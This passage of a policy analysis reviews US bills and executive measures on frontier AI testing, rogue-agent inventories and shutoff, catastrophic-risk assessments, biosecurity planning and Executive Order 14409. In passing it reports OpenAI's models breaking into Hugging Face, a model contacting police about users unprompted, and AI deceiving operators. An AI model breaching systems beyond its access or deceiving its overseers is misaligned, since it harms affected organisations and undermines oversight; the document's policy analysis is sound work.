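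The restriction mentions only information that companies provide, so it may not cover the center's own test results. The director could also publish any evaluation. Before signing an agreement, a developer would need to settle whether the results could become public, because a report of a serious flaw could hurt its sales even if no agency acted on it.

The TEST AI Act, S. 1633, is the most cautious of these bills. Senator Ben Ray Luján introduced it in May 2025 with two Republicans and two other Democrats. The U.S. Senate's *TEST AI Act of 2025* (2025) would have NIST run a pilot program, in coordination with the Energy Department, to learn whether testbeds are a good way to develop measurement standards for AI that federal agencies use. It places no duty on developers. It would mainly produce better tests, which the other programs would also need.

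The bill would give the two departments 180 days to sign an agreement and another 90 days to form a working group of at most 10 members. The group would then have a year to write a strategy. If each step took all the time allowed, NIST would have about three months left to build testbeds before its two-year deadline.

### Standards for AI agents

The Stop Rogue AI Act concerns the organizations whose networks AI agents use, and it would not test frontier models. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, who later sponsored the American AI Security Act, introduced it on September 9, 2026. Gottheimer's office argues in *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026) that most organizations cannot tell how many unauthorized agents are running in their systems, who built them or what they can reach.

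NIST would write standards for keeping a continuous inventory of agents, verifying who built and operates each one, monitoring them as they work and cutting off their access at any time. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the standards would cover tamper-proof logs of agents' actions and that NIST would have a year to finish them. For example, a bank could use the inventory to find that a supplier's software had started an agent with access to customer accounts, and then revoke that access.

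The bank would make this decision, and only for its own network. The developer could keep selling the agent to everyone else. The bill would therefore give thousands of organizations a limited power to shut off agents, without giving that power to any official. This could work well against an agent that strays inside a network with good controls, but would do little about an agent that attacks a network from outside.

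The standards would be voluntary for most organizations. Gottheimer's office says the bill would require federal agencies and contractors to build the safeguards into how they buy and deploy AI agents. Axios reports only that the bill would push contractors bidding for new work to meet the standards. Both descriptions suggest that the government would use its purchasing power to get the standards adopted, as it would with the Pentagon's AI security standards under section 1513.

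Palo Alto Networks, GoDaddy and Infoblox support the bill. They know the subject, but they also sell related services. Infoblox praised the bill for basing the discovery of agents on existing infrastructure such as the domain name system, the internet's address book. That system is central to the businesses of both Infoblox and GoDaddy. NIST would have to make sure that the standards did not simply favor the supporters' products. Warner has proposed another way to check agents, a bill that would have the Federal Trade Commission create independent bodies to vet the companies that sell them.

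### Compulsion, access, staff and money

The table compares the bills that include testing programs. The details for H.R. 9363 come from the June 22 text, which the House Science Committee amended further.

| | Can a developer decline? | What the government could see | Staff | Money authorized | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 (Energy) | No | Code, training data, weights and other materials on request | No special provision | None | 7 years |
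| S. 5616 (Commerce) | No | The developer's test results and other materials on request | Up to 50 hires outside civil-service rules; employees on loan from other agencies | $50 million | No end date |
| S. 3952 (NIST, with Energy) | Yes | Public information and what companies volunteer | Wider authority to hire technical experts | No amount in its testing provisions | 7 years for the testbeds |
| H.R. 9363 (NIST) | Yes | What companies agree to share | Up to 15 specially paid experts | $20 million a year, fiscal 2027–2032 | 5 years |
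| S. 1633 (NIST, with Energy) | No duty on developers | AI that federal agencies use | Experts as NIST considers necessary | None | Pilot program |

S. 2938 would demand the most from companies while giving the Energy Department the fewest resources. The department would have to pay for skilled red teams, secure computers and outside assessors from its existing budget. If it couldn't find the money, companies might hand over their model weights for tests that the department lacked the staff time to run.

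H.R. 9363 has a narrower scope and clearer funding. Its 15 experts could earn up to the vice president's salary, which would help NIST compete with AI companies for staff, though it probably wouldn't match what the companies pay. The authorization covers six fiscal years, although the center would close five years after enactment. FedScoop reported that a broader draft bill from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI for three years, five times the annual amount in H.R. 9363. Under either bill, Congress would have to appropriate the money separately.

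Another approach would leave much of the testing to private firms. The FRONTIER Act, one part of that draft, would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Auditors could save the government some of the money needed to build its own test teams, but if developers paid them directly, they would have a reason to please the developers.

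### Energy or Commerce

The best argument for having the Energy Department test AI models is that cleared scientists at its national laboratories already have the classified knowledge needed to judge whether a model gives correct advice on building a nuclear weapon. The laboratories also have some of the government's most powerful computers. Luján, whose state of New Mexico has two of the laboratories that work on nuclear weapons, argued that his bill would make use of the laboratories' talent (Office of Sen. Risch, 2025).

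This expertise covers only part of what the department would have to test under S. 2938. Experience with warheads is not much help in judging whether a chatbot is deceiving its operators or whether an AI product will weaken competition. The department would have to hire people for that work or borrow them from NIST.

Commerce has the advantage of a center that developers already work with. NIST also writes standards, so its staff could turn what they learn from the tests into advice for the whole industry. The House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation* presents H.R. 9363 as a way to strengthen voluntary collaboration and improve testing. As with voluntary reporting, companies may also be more candid with an agency that cannot punish them.

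Commerce would be a more awkward choice if the tester could also refuse a release, because an under secretary who blocked a leading company's new model would be working against the department's role in promoting American business. Romney's bill dealt with this partly by requiring coordination with eight agencies, including the Energy Department and the NSA, and having each lend the office at least one employee for a year or more.

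S. 3952 and the TEST AI Act would have the Commerce and Energy departments work together, which avoids choosing between them. Blackburn, who cosponsored both bills, argued that the national laboratories and NIST should cooperate to make the AI that federal agencies use more trustworthy, according to the Office of Sen. Luján. The arrangement makes sense, but it needs funding. Under S. 3952, the laboratories would generally provide their computers and staff on a reimbursable basis, and Commerce could not spend the Energy Department's money. Without its own budget for this work, NIST might have to limit the classified tests that are the main reason to involve the laboratories.

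### Objections to compulsory testing

Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a post on a blog about industrial security rules, accepted that S. 2938 would not let the Energy Department regulate AI developers. But it called the combination of mandatory disclosure and fines a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would be certain to grow into active regulation. The description is fair, since a company that must hand over its weights or stop selling its product is regulated in any ordinary sense. The prediction is less certain, because Congress could ignore the licensing requirements the department would have to recommend, and the program would expire after seven years if Congress did nothing.

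Companies could object more strongly to the lack of confidentiality rules. S. 2938 does not exempt their materials from public-records laws or limit which agencies could use them, while both CAISI bills protect information that companies provide. The general exemption for business secrets might not reassure a developer handing over its most valuable property. The sponsors could address this by borrowing the confidentiality language from H.R. 9363. Both S. 2938 and S. 5061 would also create a risk that spies steal the government's copy of the weights. That risk is harder to address, although the department has long experience protecting nuclear secrets.

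People who want stricter rules could object that S. 2938 would require testing but let a company ignore the results. Supporters can reply that a formal warning would still have an effect, because an executive would have a hard time explaining to customers, Congress or a jury why the company released a model days after federal scientists described how it helped a novice make a toxin. The warning would have this effect only if people found out about it, and the bill does not require the department to publish its reports, some of which could be classified.

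Opponents of mandatory testing can point out that voluntary testing already exists through CAISI's agreements and under Executive Order 14409. If the leading developers cooperate, a mandate might add paperwork without finding many more dangers. But as with voluntary incident reports, the developers that expect bad results have the most reason to decline, and a company that has joined can withdraw when cooperation becomes inconvenient.

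The burden on innovation depends heavily on the bill. S. 2938 would not delay a developer that answered requests promptly, so the main burden would be preparing materials and protecting them. Romney's bill could have delayed a release by months, even for a model that eventually passed. Its sponsors tried to limit the burden by covering only extreme risks and very large models, and by stating that new requirements should not keep new companies out of the market.

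### Status

None of these bills has become law. S. 2938 went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and LegisLetter still listed that referral as the latest action in June 2026. The Lobby News' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* instead lists hearings in the Senate Homeland Security Committee. The bill's text names only the Commerce Committee, so that entry may be a mistake.

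H.R. 9363 has gone furthest. The House Science Committee approved an amended version 29 to 0, and the bill-tracking website Modern Action listed no later step as of early August. The unanimous vote suggests that members of both parties can accept a center with no power to compel anyone. At the end of August, Modern Action still listed S. 3952 in the Senate Commerce Committee, with an order for a corrected reprint as its latest action.

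The Commerce Committee passed an earlier version of the TEST AI Act, but it never reached a floor vote, CDO Magazine (2025) reported. The current bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *TEST AI Act of 2025*. The Stop Rogue AI Act came late in the session, and Axios noted in its report on the bill that other AI bills had gained little traction. That same week, U.S. officials were urging other G20 governments to take a hands-off approach to regulating AI.

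## Threat assessments and planning bodies in homeland security, health and defense bills

The testing bills would have government scientists examine AI models. Another group of measures would have an agency study a danger and write an assessment or strategy, or set up a committee to do so. Most place no requirements on AI developers, which has probably helped them advance. Two are law, and a third has passed the House. The table covers the four that deal with homeland security and health.

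| | Product | Deadline | Who receives it | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 | Assessment of catastrophic risks; annex to federal disaster plans | Assessment within one year, then every ten years; no date for the annex | Four congressional committees (assessment) | An exercise within a year of the annex, then a report on it |
| H.R. 1736 | Assessment of terrorist use of generative AI | One year, then yearly for five years | Six congressional committees; public part online | A briefing within 30 days |
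| S. 2399 (2023) | Risk assessments on AI and biological or chemical weapons | None | No required reader | "Strategic initiatives or activities" of the agency's choice |
| S. 501 (2025) | Public health strategy for AI threats | 180 days | Senate health committee, House Energy and Commerce, others with jurisdiction | No required action |

### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022

In June 2022, Senators Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, introduced a bill on disasters large enough to set back civilization or end it. The U.S. Congress' *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) would have required the president to form an interagency committee within 90 days and, with its help, to assess the risks and write a strategy for looking after civilians. A further report would have covered whether the government's plans for continuing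 to operate were adequate.

Congress put a reduced version, without the presidential committee or the report on continuity plans, into the defense act that became law on December 23, 2022. The act made the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) responsible for the work, in coordination with officials from across the government. The Director of National Intelligence was on the original list of participants but is not on the enacted one. The secretary and FEMA can add others.

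The law's examples of catastrophic threats, listed in the U.S. Code, include pandemics, nuclear war, supervolcanoes and "intentional or accidental threats arising from the use and development of emerging technologies." The law does not name AI, but AI easily fits that last description, which covers loss of control as well as misuse because it includes accidental threats.

The assessment had to estimate the total risk over the next 30 years and, where experts could do so credibly, the likelihood and consequences of each major threat. It also had to forecast whether the risk would rise or fall significantly over ten years, and recommend any legislation that would help the government evaluate that risk. The recipients were the armed services committees of both chambers, the Senate homeland security committee and the House transportation committee, but not the House Homeland Security Committee,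 which later handled H.R. 1736.

Homeland Security had until December 23, 2023, to deliver the assessment. RAND researchers Van Abel, Yonekura and colleagues (2024) prepared it for the department and FEMA. According to Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, the department published it around the end of October 2024, some ten months late. The newsletter *RAND's Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024) lists AI among the six hazards the researchers examined and reports that the overall risk was rising.

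The department eventually produced the assessment Congress ordered, and it included AI without an explicit instruction to do so. The law requires a new assessment only every ten years, so the next one is not due until December 2033. That interval may be short enough for supervolcanoes, but it suits AI badly. The first assessment came out 21 months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and the law does not require the department to revisit the subject because of that incident. The department could still do so voluntarily, and the assessment had to propose ways to evaluate the risk continually.

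### Planning for the aftermath

The law's other main requirement is an annex to each of the Federal Interagency Operational Plans, the government's joint disaster plans. The annex must contain a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs after a catastrophe. Planners must assume that several levels of infrastructure are offline, state and local governments can barely function and the military is too busy to help much.

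For a scenario in which an AI system breaks into control networks and leaves several states without power and water for weeks, the annex should explain how agencies would get food to people and work with relief organizations. It need not explain how anyone would stop the AI system. But it must describe the legal authorities the government should use, and the secretary must recommend to Congress any additional authorities that would help agencies carry out the strategy. Planners working through this scenario might notice that they had no clear power over the AI system, and the recommendations would give them a formal way to report that.

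The law gives them no such power. Its rule of construction, also in the U.S. Code, limits the secretary's new authority to coordinating and facilitating the assessments and reports. The rule is broader than the clause in H.R. 3919, which applied only to one element of the NSA playbook.

Congress also weakened the schedule. The bill as introduced would have given the president one year to finish the strategy, but the enacted law sets no deadline for the annex. FEMA must lead an exercise to test the strategy within a year after the annex is in place, and the secretary must report to Congress within a year after the exercise, so a delay in writing the annex would postpone both. Section 6601, on the NSA's guidance against AI theft, has the same weakness.

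### Yearly assessments of terrorist use of AI

H.R. 1736, from Representative August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, covers a narrower threat on a faster schedule. The U.S. Congress' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 1736* (2025), which Pfluger offered in committee, would have the Secretary of Homeland Security consult the Director of National Intelligence and assess each year how terrorists use generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The first assessment would be due within a year of enactment, and five more would follow.

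Each assessment would have to analyze incidents from the previous calendar year in which a foreign terrorist organization or an individual used, or tried to use, generative AI to spread violent extremist messages and recruit people to violence, or to improve the ability to develop or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The department would also have to recommend ways to counter the threat.

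The word "individual" is not limited by nationality, so an American acting alone would count. The list of purposes is more restrictive. The department would not have to include a man who used a chatbot to plan a pipe bomb attack, or a terrorist group that used AI to break into a hospital's network, because neither case involves propaganda or one of the four kinds of weapons. It could still discuss them, since the overall subject is any terrorist threat from generative AI. Adding conventional explosives and cyberattacks to the list would require the department to cover such cases.

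The reports could also be slow. If the bill became law on December 15, 2026, the first assessment would be due a year later and would have to cover incidents in 2026. If a terrorist group then tried to use a chatbot to make a nerve agent in January 2027, the department could wait until the second assessment, in December 2028, to report the attempt, when the model involved would probably be obsolete.

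For urgent warnings, the bill relies on fusion centers, state-owned offices that combine intelligence from federal, state and local agencies. Homeland Security would have to review what the centers learn about terrorist use of AI and send relevant information back to them. The FBI and the intelligence agencies would have to share what they know with the department. This could help state police long before the yearly report does, but the bill sets no deadline for sharing any of the information.

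### What Homeland Security would not see

H.R. 1736 does not include AI companies among the organizations that would have to share information. The company that runs a chatbot may be the only one that knows a user asked for help with a toxin, especially if the model refused and the user gave up. The bill's assessment would cover such attempts, but Homeland Security would learn of them only if the company volunteered the information or investigators found it some other way.

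Moran's reporting bill, H.R. 9477, would fill only part of this gap, because its near-miss category leaves out requests that a model's safeguards block. An assessment based on both sources could therefore still undercount failed attempts, even though information about them would help identify who is making them and how.

The Homeland Security assessment would go to the homeland security and intelligence committees of both chambers, the Senate Commerce Committee and the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The secretary would have to brief them within 30 days. Homeland Security would post the unclassified part online, without anything marked "For Official Use Only" or exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, so the public version might be fairly general. The committees could use the classified annex to write legislation, but neither they nor the department would have to act on the recommendations.

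The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 1736, Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2025) estimated that the bill would cost less than $500,000 from 2026 through 2030 and found no mandate on private companies. At that cost, the Department of Homeland Security would probably mostly assemble intelligence it already had, which the bill allows. This would have some value if the information is scattered across agencies, but the money would not pay for much new investigation.

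Civil-liberties groups might object to the section on propaganda because the bill does not define "violent extremist messaging," and some extreme speech by Americans is legal. The bill does require the secretary to ensure that the work complies with laws on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. Unlike the weapons section, the propaganda section could lead the department to count a very large number of AI-generated posts, and officials would need a rule for deciding which ones belonged in a report on terrorism.

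### How far H.R. 1736 got

The House Homeland Security Committee approved H.R. 1736 on September 3, 2025. The full House passed it by voice vote on November 19 under suspended rules that allowed forty minutes of debate, according to LegiScan's *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2025). The House generally suspends its rules for bills that few members oppose, and a voice vote leaves no record of how each member voted.

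The bill went to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs the next day, and LegiScan showed no later action as of September 2026. On June 11, 2026, Senators Rick Scott of Florida and Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming, both Republicans, introduced a Senate bill with the same title and purpose, the U.S. Congress' *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2026), which went to the same committee.

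The House bill, H.R. 1736, could still become law sooner than S. 4762, because it would go to the president if the Senate passed it unchanged, while S. 4762 would have to pass both chambers. The Senate would have to act before the Congress ends in January 2027, and the House bill's history suggests that a lack of opposition is not enough to get floor time there.

### AI and biological weapons

H.R. 1736 would require a count of attempts to make biological weapons with AI, but it would not prepare hospitals and laboratories for one that succeeded. In 2023, Senators Ted Budd (R-N.C.) and Ed Markey (D-Mass.) proposed two bills on that subject, one to assess the risk and one to plan a response.

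Biologists use AI to help design drugs, and some researchers worry that others could misuse it to produce dangerous compounds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). Health agencies also have reason to plan because a new pathogen might resist the drugs and vaccines they stockpile, and they would have to respond whether or not anyone identified the AI model that helped design it.

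The first bill, the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (S. 2399, 2023), would have directed the Assistant Secretary for Preparedness and Response, the head of emergency planning at the Department of Health and Human Services, to assess whether advances in AI could help someone develop new pathogens, biological weapons or chemical weapons. It specifically mentioned open-source models, which anyone can download, and large language models, the kind behind chatbots. It covered unintentional development as well as deliberate misuse.

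Besides a study, the bill ordered the assistant secretary to "implement strategic initiatives or activities" on the question. But it did not define the initiatives, set a deadline or require a report. The assistant secretary could have put a summary in the National Health Security Strategy, the department's general plan for health emergencies, but this was optional. One small research project might have satisfied the requirement, and Congress would have had trouble showing otherwise.

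S. 2399 went to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions and lapsed in January 2025. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* lists it as defunct, and the sponsors do not appear to have reintroduced it.

### The health strategy

Budd and Markey reintroduced the second bill as S. 501 on February 10, 2025. The U.S. Congress' *Strategy for Public Health Preparedness and Response to Artificial Intelligence Threats* (2025) would give the Secretary of Health and Human Services 180 days to send Congress a strategy for dealing with AI misuse. The secretary would have to consult AI experts and companies that develop medicines and other products for health emergencies.

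The strategy would have to do the following:

1. Set out a framework for preparing for and responding to the misuse of AI.
2. Identify the secretary's own duties and goals, with metrics for judging success.
3. Identify gaps in public health capabilities and ways to close them.
4. Propose ways to reduce the risks of AI misuse, including at least the development of biological weapons and the design of viruses and bacteria that resist treatment.

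The metrics make S. 501 more demanding than most preparedness bills. If the strategy set a goal of identifying an unknown virus within three days, a committee could ask two years later how long identification actually took. The committee would have to request that information itself, because the bill does not require anyone to report on progress. The bill also does not require the department to update the strategy, which would reflect what AI could do in the law's first six months.

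S. 501's one lasting legal effect would be to amend the Public Health Service Act so that the coordinating role of the Assistant Secretary for Preparedness and Response in emergencies includes the responses covered by the strategy. This would make a particular official responsible for the plan, but would provide no authority over AI companies and no additional money.

S. 501 is narrower than S. 2399 in one important way, because it addresses "misuse" and so might not cover a research team that accidentally created a dangerous virus with an AI tool. The announcement of the 2023 pair, Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd, Markey Introduce Bipartisan Bills to Prepare for AI Threats*, also emphasized chemical weapons, which the 2025 text does not name. The secretary could add both risks. The two bills made more sense together, since a department planning its response to AI threats would benefit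 from a continuing assessment of them.

In June 2026, LegiList's *Strategy for Public Health Preparedness and Response to Artificial Intelligence Threats* (2025) still listed S. 501 as being in the Senate health committee, to which it was referred on the day it was introduced.

### The pandemic law as a vehicle

A bill this small could pass as part of the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, which Congress has to renew periodically. The Senate health committee's renewal bill, the *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness And Response Act (PAHPARA)*, included a milder measure on AI. Under section 407, the Department of Health and Human Services would have commissioned the National Academies, a private institution that advises the government on science, to study how AI could threaten health security. A study would come before any strategy and would commit the department to less than a strategy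 would.

Other parts of the renewal bill may have mattered as much for AI. Section 405 would have updated federal guidance to help companies that make DNA to order better screen requests for dangerous sequences. Someone who designed a virus with AI would still need physical DNA to make it. Section 402 would have created an anonymous, voluntary and no-fault system for reporting laboratory accidents, much like the confidential reporting program for pilots. Such a system could also be a model for reporting AI flaws.

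The renewal has been overdue since 2023. *The Future of PAHPA and National Public Health Preparedness* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Congress included it in a 2024 year-end spending package, then removed it along with many other provisions after members of Trump's transition team objected to the package's size. AI does not appear to have been the reason. In early 2026, Representatives Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, and Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who later cosponsored the FRONTIER Act, asked for public input on a new version and expected to release text that year.

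Any federal health strategy would also have to account for Executive Order 14239, which Murphy notes shifts disaster planning from the federal government to states and local governments. A state health department may be able to stockpile masks, but it is poorly placed to judge which AI models can help design a virus. S. 501 does not require the secretary to share the unclassified findings with the states, but the bill would be more useful under this arrangement if the secretary did.

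### The Pentagon's planning bodies

The defense act for fiscal year 2026 created planning bodies inside the Pentagon. Section 1535 directs the Secretary of Defense to create an AI Futures Steering Committee, according to an April 2026 summary by the Congressional Research Service. The committee is to shape the department's strategy for advanced AI, analyze the development and effects of related technologies, and identify the resources the department will need.

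A neighboring provision, section 1533, calls for a team from different parts of the department to write a common framework for assessing the AI models the department develops or buys. The framework must include performance standards, testing procedures and security requirements. The committee's mandate is broader and includes where the technology is going. Either group could have noticed a danger like the Hugging Face break-in, but the committee seems better placed to consider how the military would respond if one of its own AI systems behaved that way.

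The secretary can act on the committee's ideas more easily than the other agencies can act on their assessments. If the committee concluded that every AI agent on a military network needed an independent off switch, he could order that for the department without a new law, but he could also do nothing. An order would apply to AI companies only through their contracts with the Pentagon, as the security standards in section 1513 do.

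Section 1532 goes beyond planning by forbidding the department to use or acquire AI from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and its backer High Flyer, or AI systems from China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. The secretary can waive the ban case by case for research, testing and certain national security work. Congress set the ban in advance for whole categories of suppliers, and it covers only the department's own use. DeepSeek can still offer its models to everyone else, so this is not halt authority either.

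### The 2027 defense bill and S. 4656

The next defense act (H.R. 8800 in the House, S. 4784 in the Senate) could add to these provisions, though its prospects were still uncertain in mid-November. A final text could also include the threat-sharing and test-bed sections of S. 4615 and the narrow antitrust exemption. None of these proposals would create halt authority.

S. 4656 would require frontier AI contractors to report incidents. This is closer to the mandatory reporting in H.R. 9477 than to the planning measures, but it would cover only companies that sell to the government. Tying reporting to contracts has a practical advantage, because an agency that buys AI already has contract managers who can ask questions about a report. The agency could also decline to renew the contract of a company that concealed an incident.

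The drawback of S. 4656 is that a developer with no government work would not have to report, even if it had the most capable model in the country. H.R. 9477 would let Commerce designate such a developer on the basis of its model. Congress could use contracts to start collecting reports while Commerce wrote the rules that H.R. 9477 requires, because agencies have more experience with contract terms than with deciding which AI models are dangerous.

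## AI incident plans made without a new statute

The executive branch can plan for AI incidents without the vote in Congress that S. 4656 needs. Between January 2025 and October 2026, it used existing powers to produce the five measures below. They direct federal agencies, but companies can decline to participate.

| Measure | Date | What it offers in an incident | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
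| CISA's AI collaboration playbook | January 2025 | Checklists for sharing information about attacks on AI systems | Companies that choose to |
| AI Action Plan | July 2025 | Recommendations for updating response procedures | Agencies |
| Executive Order 14409 | June 2026 | Clearinghouse for software weaknesses; early government access to new models | Agencies; companies that choose to |
| White House accord | September 2026 | Internal controls and outside auditors | Six companies, by promise |
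| Super Intelligence Force | October 2026 | Review of how agencies learn of AI failures | A group of senior officials |

### Instructions for responders

CISA published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in the last week of the Biden administration. The agency had held two exercises in 2024 in which officials and companies rehearsed cybersecurity incidents involving AI. The playbook lists what a company should tell CISA about an attack or a weakness and explains what CISA will do with the information, such as analyzing it and warning others.

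For example, if someone hijacked a freight company's truck-routing AI system, the company could work through the checklist and CISA could alert other companies using the same software. If the company did not report the attack, CISA might learn of it from the news. The playbook is also about cybersecurity, so it is less useful when a model causes damage without being attacked.

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that CISA revise the playbooks civilian agencies follow after a security breach, so that an agency's security chief would consult its AI chief and CAISI. The plan also called for NIST to help build AI into the standards and equipment of incident-response teams, and for the Department of Homeland Security to set up an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, where organizations could exchange warnings about AI threats.

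The plan's testing work is easier to trace than its incident-response work. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research group, still treated the playbook revision and the sharing center as work to be done. By then CAISI had already compared leading American models with DeepSeek's and helped OpenAI and Anthropic find weaknesses in their jailbreak defenses.

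That progress did not last. According to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), the center had no permanent leader in November 2026 and had stopped publishing its research. The administration had hired and fired a director within days in April, and the replacement resigned after a few months. Officials had renamed the center and informally asked its staff to report to a White House office. Critics feared the White House could soften the center's findings to suit the industry, while others thought being closer to the president might bring it more money.

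### What Executive Order 14409 tells agencies to do

Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on June 2, 2026, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos model had shown that AI could find software weaknesses much faster than people can. The order deals mostly with preparing for AI-assisted hacking.

CISA had 30 days to issue directives on defending civilian agencies' networks. These directives are binding under a power Congress gave Homeland Security in 2014. CISA was also to help states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools, including frontier models where appropriate.

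The Treasury Department had the same 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with companies that wanted to join. The clearinghouse would coordinate searches for software weaknesses, check the results and decide which to fix first, which is useful when several companies' models find the same weakness in the same week. But it deals with flaws in software that AI might exploit, and the order gives it no role when an AI system itself goes wrong.

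Agencies were to design the voluntary review of new models within 60 days. The NSA director uses a classified test to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models." A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "trusted partners," such as infrastructure companies. The developer and the government would choose these partners together.

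The administration weakened the review before Trump signed the order. An early unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, and a later one allowed 90 days. David Sacks, an investor and former White House adviser, welcomed the cut to 30 days because companies could fit the review around their other preparations without delaying a release. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) also quotes him as saying that the review should apply only to models with a major advance in hacking ability, not to every new version.

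In response to the order, Senator Hawley called on Congress to enact S. 2938 and make the reviews mandatory, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026).

### An unpublished framework

The White House finished the framework by August 3 and reviewed it with companies the next day, but did not release the text. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that the order classifies the hacking test and its threshold but not the framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on September 10 that the framework was still unpublished.

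Public information about the framework comes mainly from unnamed people briefed on the meetings, whom Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites. By their account, the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and it does not clearly define either condition. Models would stay in high-security environments during the review, with detailed logs of who used them. Several officials would share the review, so no single office would be responsible for it.

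The framework's exclusion of open models is a serious gap. Developers cannot recall published weights, so testing before release matters most for these models. The administration may have excluded them to avoid discouraging American companies from publishing models, especially when Chinese developers publish theirs.

Secrecy also divides the industry. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies at the August 4 meeting agreed to the arrangement but that smaller laboratories were unhappy. A small company that has not seen the framework cannot easily tell whether its next model should go through the review.

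In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu raises a related objection to how the NSA uses its classified test. She argues that because the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, no outsider can catch a mistake. She proposes that federally funded research centers check the assessments and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. The executive branch could probably do both without Congress.

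### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The White House accord of September 2026 relies on its signers to check themselves. On December 3, administration officials met Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by December 31. The companies are also to announce, by that date, a process for controls meant to keep models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways." By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance.

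These controls address the kind of failure that let OpenAI's models reach Hugging Face, so they could prevent some incidents. But none of the announced dates is for reporting failed controls to the government. In early November the Associated Press reported that the administration had not explained how it would monitor the accord. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies over deceptive promises to the public, which might give the accord a little legal weight, but nothing suggests that the commission plans to enforce the accord this way.

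The Super Intelligence Force is closer to incident planning. Trump announced it on October 4. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it, and its other leaders are the FTC chairman, the Pentagon's technology chief and the head of the federal personnel office. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's proper role, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). If the period began with the announcement, the report is due on February 1, 2027, a few weeks into the new Congress.

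The group will also review how agencies learn of AI breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other failures, a problem that Representative Moran's reporting bill also addresses. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) adds that the group will recommend ways to improve the response, including under existing authorities. The Force could give agencies a single place to send reports and settle which agency leads a response, and both would be worth doing even if Congress passed Moran's bill. However, the Force could not require developers to report incidents in the first place.

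### Three capacities

These measures can be judged by the three capacities that Egan and colleagues, in a November 2025 CNAS report, argue the government needs. Situational awareness means noticing and understanding new AI abilities and dangers. Policy agility means changing rules quickly when the evidence changes. Incident response means containing the damage from an AI incident and learning from it.

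Each capacity supports the others. If testers discover that a new model can find weaknesses in hospital equipment, officials can warn hospitals and prepare response teams before an attack. If one happens anyway, a review can show the testers what they missed. Egan and colleagues note that once a frontier model gains an ability, cheaper and open models usually gain it soon after, so early testing can give officials time to prepare even if the first developer behaves responsibly.

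Most of the report's nine main recommendations need no new law. Agencies could write contingency plans for particular AI scenarios, rehearse them with companies and set up a process for reviewing major incidents. The report also recommends that a White House office and the National Security Council lead a working group on AI and national security.

Egan and colleagues ask Congress to protect AI company employees who report dangers, receive regular reports from the working group on emerging risks and policy options, and fund CAISI at $59.2 million a year, about six times its current $10 million. They also want officials to draft a plan for compulsory reporting or testing in case voluntary cooperation fails, but they do not ask for either right away.

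They already saw reasons for companies to share less. Anthropic drew criticism when it disclosed that one of its models sometimes tried to contact the police about users' apparent crimes, although later tests found similar behavior in competitors' models. Another developer reportedly received legal advice not to work with the government on tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, because the results might expose it to lawsuits or regulation.

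### What requires an act of Congress

The president can direct agencies, but only a statute can create a new legal duty for companies in general. Presidents sometimes rely on existing laws instead. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests. The Commerce Department proposed a rule to make those reports regular, but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order. By contrast, the section on model reviews in Executive Order 14409 does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance.

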